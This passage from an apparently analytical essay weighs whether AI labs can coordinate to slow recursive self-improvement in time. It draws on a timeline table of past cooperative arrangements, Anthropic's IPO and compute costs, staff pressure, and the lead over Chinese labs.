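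The last three columns of the table assume that AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027 (Todd's extrapolation), the end of 2028 (the date in Jack Clark's forecast, close to the three-year median) or 2035.

| What people did | Dates | Time taken | 13 months left | 25 months left | Over 8 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested each other's models and published the results | June–August 2025 | Under 3 months | Fits several times | Fits | Fits |
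| Let in an outside evaluator, who published findings | August–November 2026 | 12 weeks | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Published tests that a joint paper had asked for | July–December 2025 | 5 months | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Set up a research fund and chose its first projects | July 2025–February 2026 | 7 months | Fits, but results may come too late | Fits | Fits |
| Turned an accord into each company's own standards | September 2026–January 2027 (planned) | 4 months | Fits; a common standard needs an early start | Fits | Fits |
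| Negotiated an information-sharing agreement | July 2023–March 2025 | 20 months | Only by extending the existing one | Just fits | Fits |
| Passed a state safety law | February 2024–January 2026 | 23 months | Only if the first bill succeeds | Just fits | Fits |
| Passed a federal exemption for sharing warnings | November 2011–December 2015 | 4 years | Only if Congress moves much faster | Only if Congress moves faster | Fits |
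| Paused together without inspections | March–November 1958 | 7 months | Possible, but fragile | Possible, but fragile | Possible, but fragile |
| Negotiated a treaty limiting tests | October 1958–August 1963 | Almost 5 years | Too slow | Too slow | Fits |

An arrangement also has to start early enough to do some good. A law that takes effect in month 12 of 13 will have little time to change what labs do. But some of the slower work has already started. The Standards Authority has a planned launch date, and Banks and Schiff have a finished text.

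### What changes the labs' willingness

Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion.

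Anthropic's new shareholders can't make the company move faster by their votes alone. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose.

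Compute costs probably put more pressure on Anthropic than shareholder votes do. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the company's compute commitments at $895.4 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, and the record listing would cover only 9% of them. To meet them, Anthropic needs rapid growth, more investment or both, and a long slowdown could threaten either.

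Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. If that reading is right, Anthropic sold shares on the basis of a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, which its chief executive wants the law to limit.

OpenAI has put off its own stock market listing until at least 2027 while it continues its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The delay is a real sacrifice, but OpenAI still needs capital. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and expects the market's reaction to discourage even companies that sincerely want to slow down.

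A widening lead would also weaken the leader's interest in a deal. If Anthropic improved at 1.9 times the old pace and a rival at 1.4 times, Anthropic would gain a lead in one year equal to half a year of progress at the old pace. Anthropic and OpenAI are still close enough that both have a reason to agree on terms.

Accidents can lead labs to cooperate quickly. The accord was signed ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Martin lists the break-in first among the reasons public opinion changed, followed by Anthropic's report that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons.

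Staff have applied pressure too. "Pacing the Frontier" had grown to 1,386 signatures by mid-September, according to the Korean forum post *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Shortly before Amodei's essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning. Labs can't easily replace such people, so they have reason to take their objections seriously. But many employees also own shares, which could lose value in a slowdown.

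### The labs outside the agreement

The companies whose leaders called for a slowdown in September are all American. Their strongest Chinese competitors often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This limits how much time American labs can gain by slowing down on their own. Suppose they are seven months ahead and Chinese labs keep a steady pace. If the American labs stop completely, the Chinese labs catch up in seven months. If the American labs continue at half speed, the Chinese labs catch up in 14 months, during which the American labs make seven months of progress. Either way, American labs delay their own progress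 by seven months before they lose the lead, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

Two things could extend this limit. Chinese labs learn partly by distilling American models, so a slower American frontier might slow them too. And if AI keeps American labs at 1.9 times their old pace while Chinese labs stay at the old one, the lead grows each year by almost 11 months of progress at the old pace. American labs would then have more time to spare, though they would also have reached more dangerous capabilities. Chinese labs can use AI in their research as well, so the lead would probably grow less.

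Chinese developers have made safety promises beyond Zhipu AI's at Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Among other things, they promised to test their models and be more open about them, but they did not promise to limit the speed of development.

According to ABC News, Amodei thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach with authoritarian governments. Common testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. The diplomatic record suggests that even the easiest agreement could take a year. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and a year later they affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to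 use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to slow research or admit inspectors to make that statement.

Labs that stay out of an agreement weaken some forms of cooperation much more than others. American labs can share safety methods and test open-weight models whatever Chinese labs decide, but if they agree to slow development and Chinese labs don't, their lead shrinks every month.

### Does cooperation get easier near the threshold?

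One view is that labs will cooperate once the danger is obvious, as in the stag hunt described earlier. Rival leaders endorsed Amodei's September essay quickly, which gives this view some support.

The opposite view is that the prize also looks closest near the threshold, and rivals may never get a later chance to punish a lab that breaks an agreement. Fortune doubted in June that labs would agree to pause with stock market listings approaching. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) point out that Amodei called for a slowdown in the same months that METR was examining Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic says its figures for AI-led research and compute would probably change if the labs coordinated. That may be sincere, but it doesn't commit the company to anything until the other labs act.

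So far, the approach of recursive self-improvement has made labs more willing to sign principles and admit evaluators, but they have given up little speed. It has also made some information harder to share, because evidence about how AI accelerates research becomes more valuable to rivals as the acceleration grows. A serious accident could still change this, but labs can't base their plans on one.

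Labs that wait are also assuming they will recognise the threshold when they reach it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic did not notice an earlier acceleration until after it had happened. Labs that delay negotiations until the evidence is clear could already have passed the point at which they meant to slow down.
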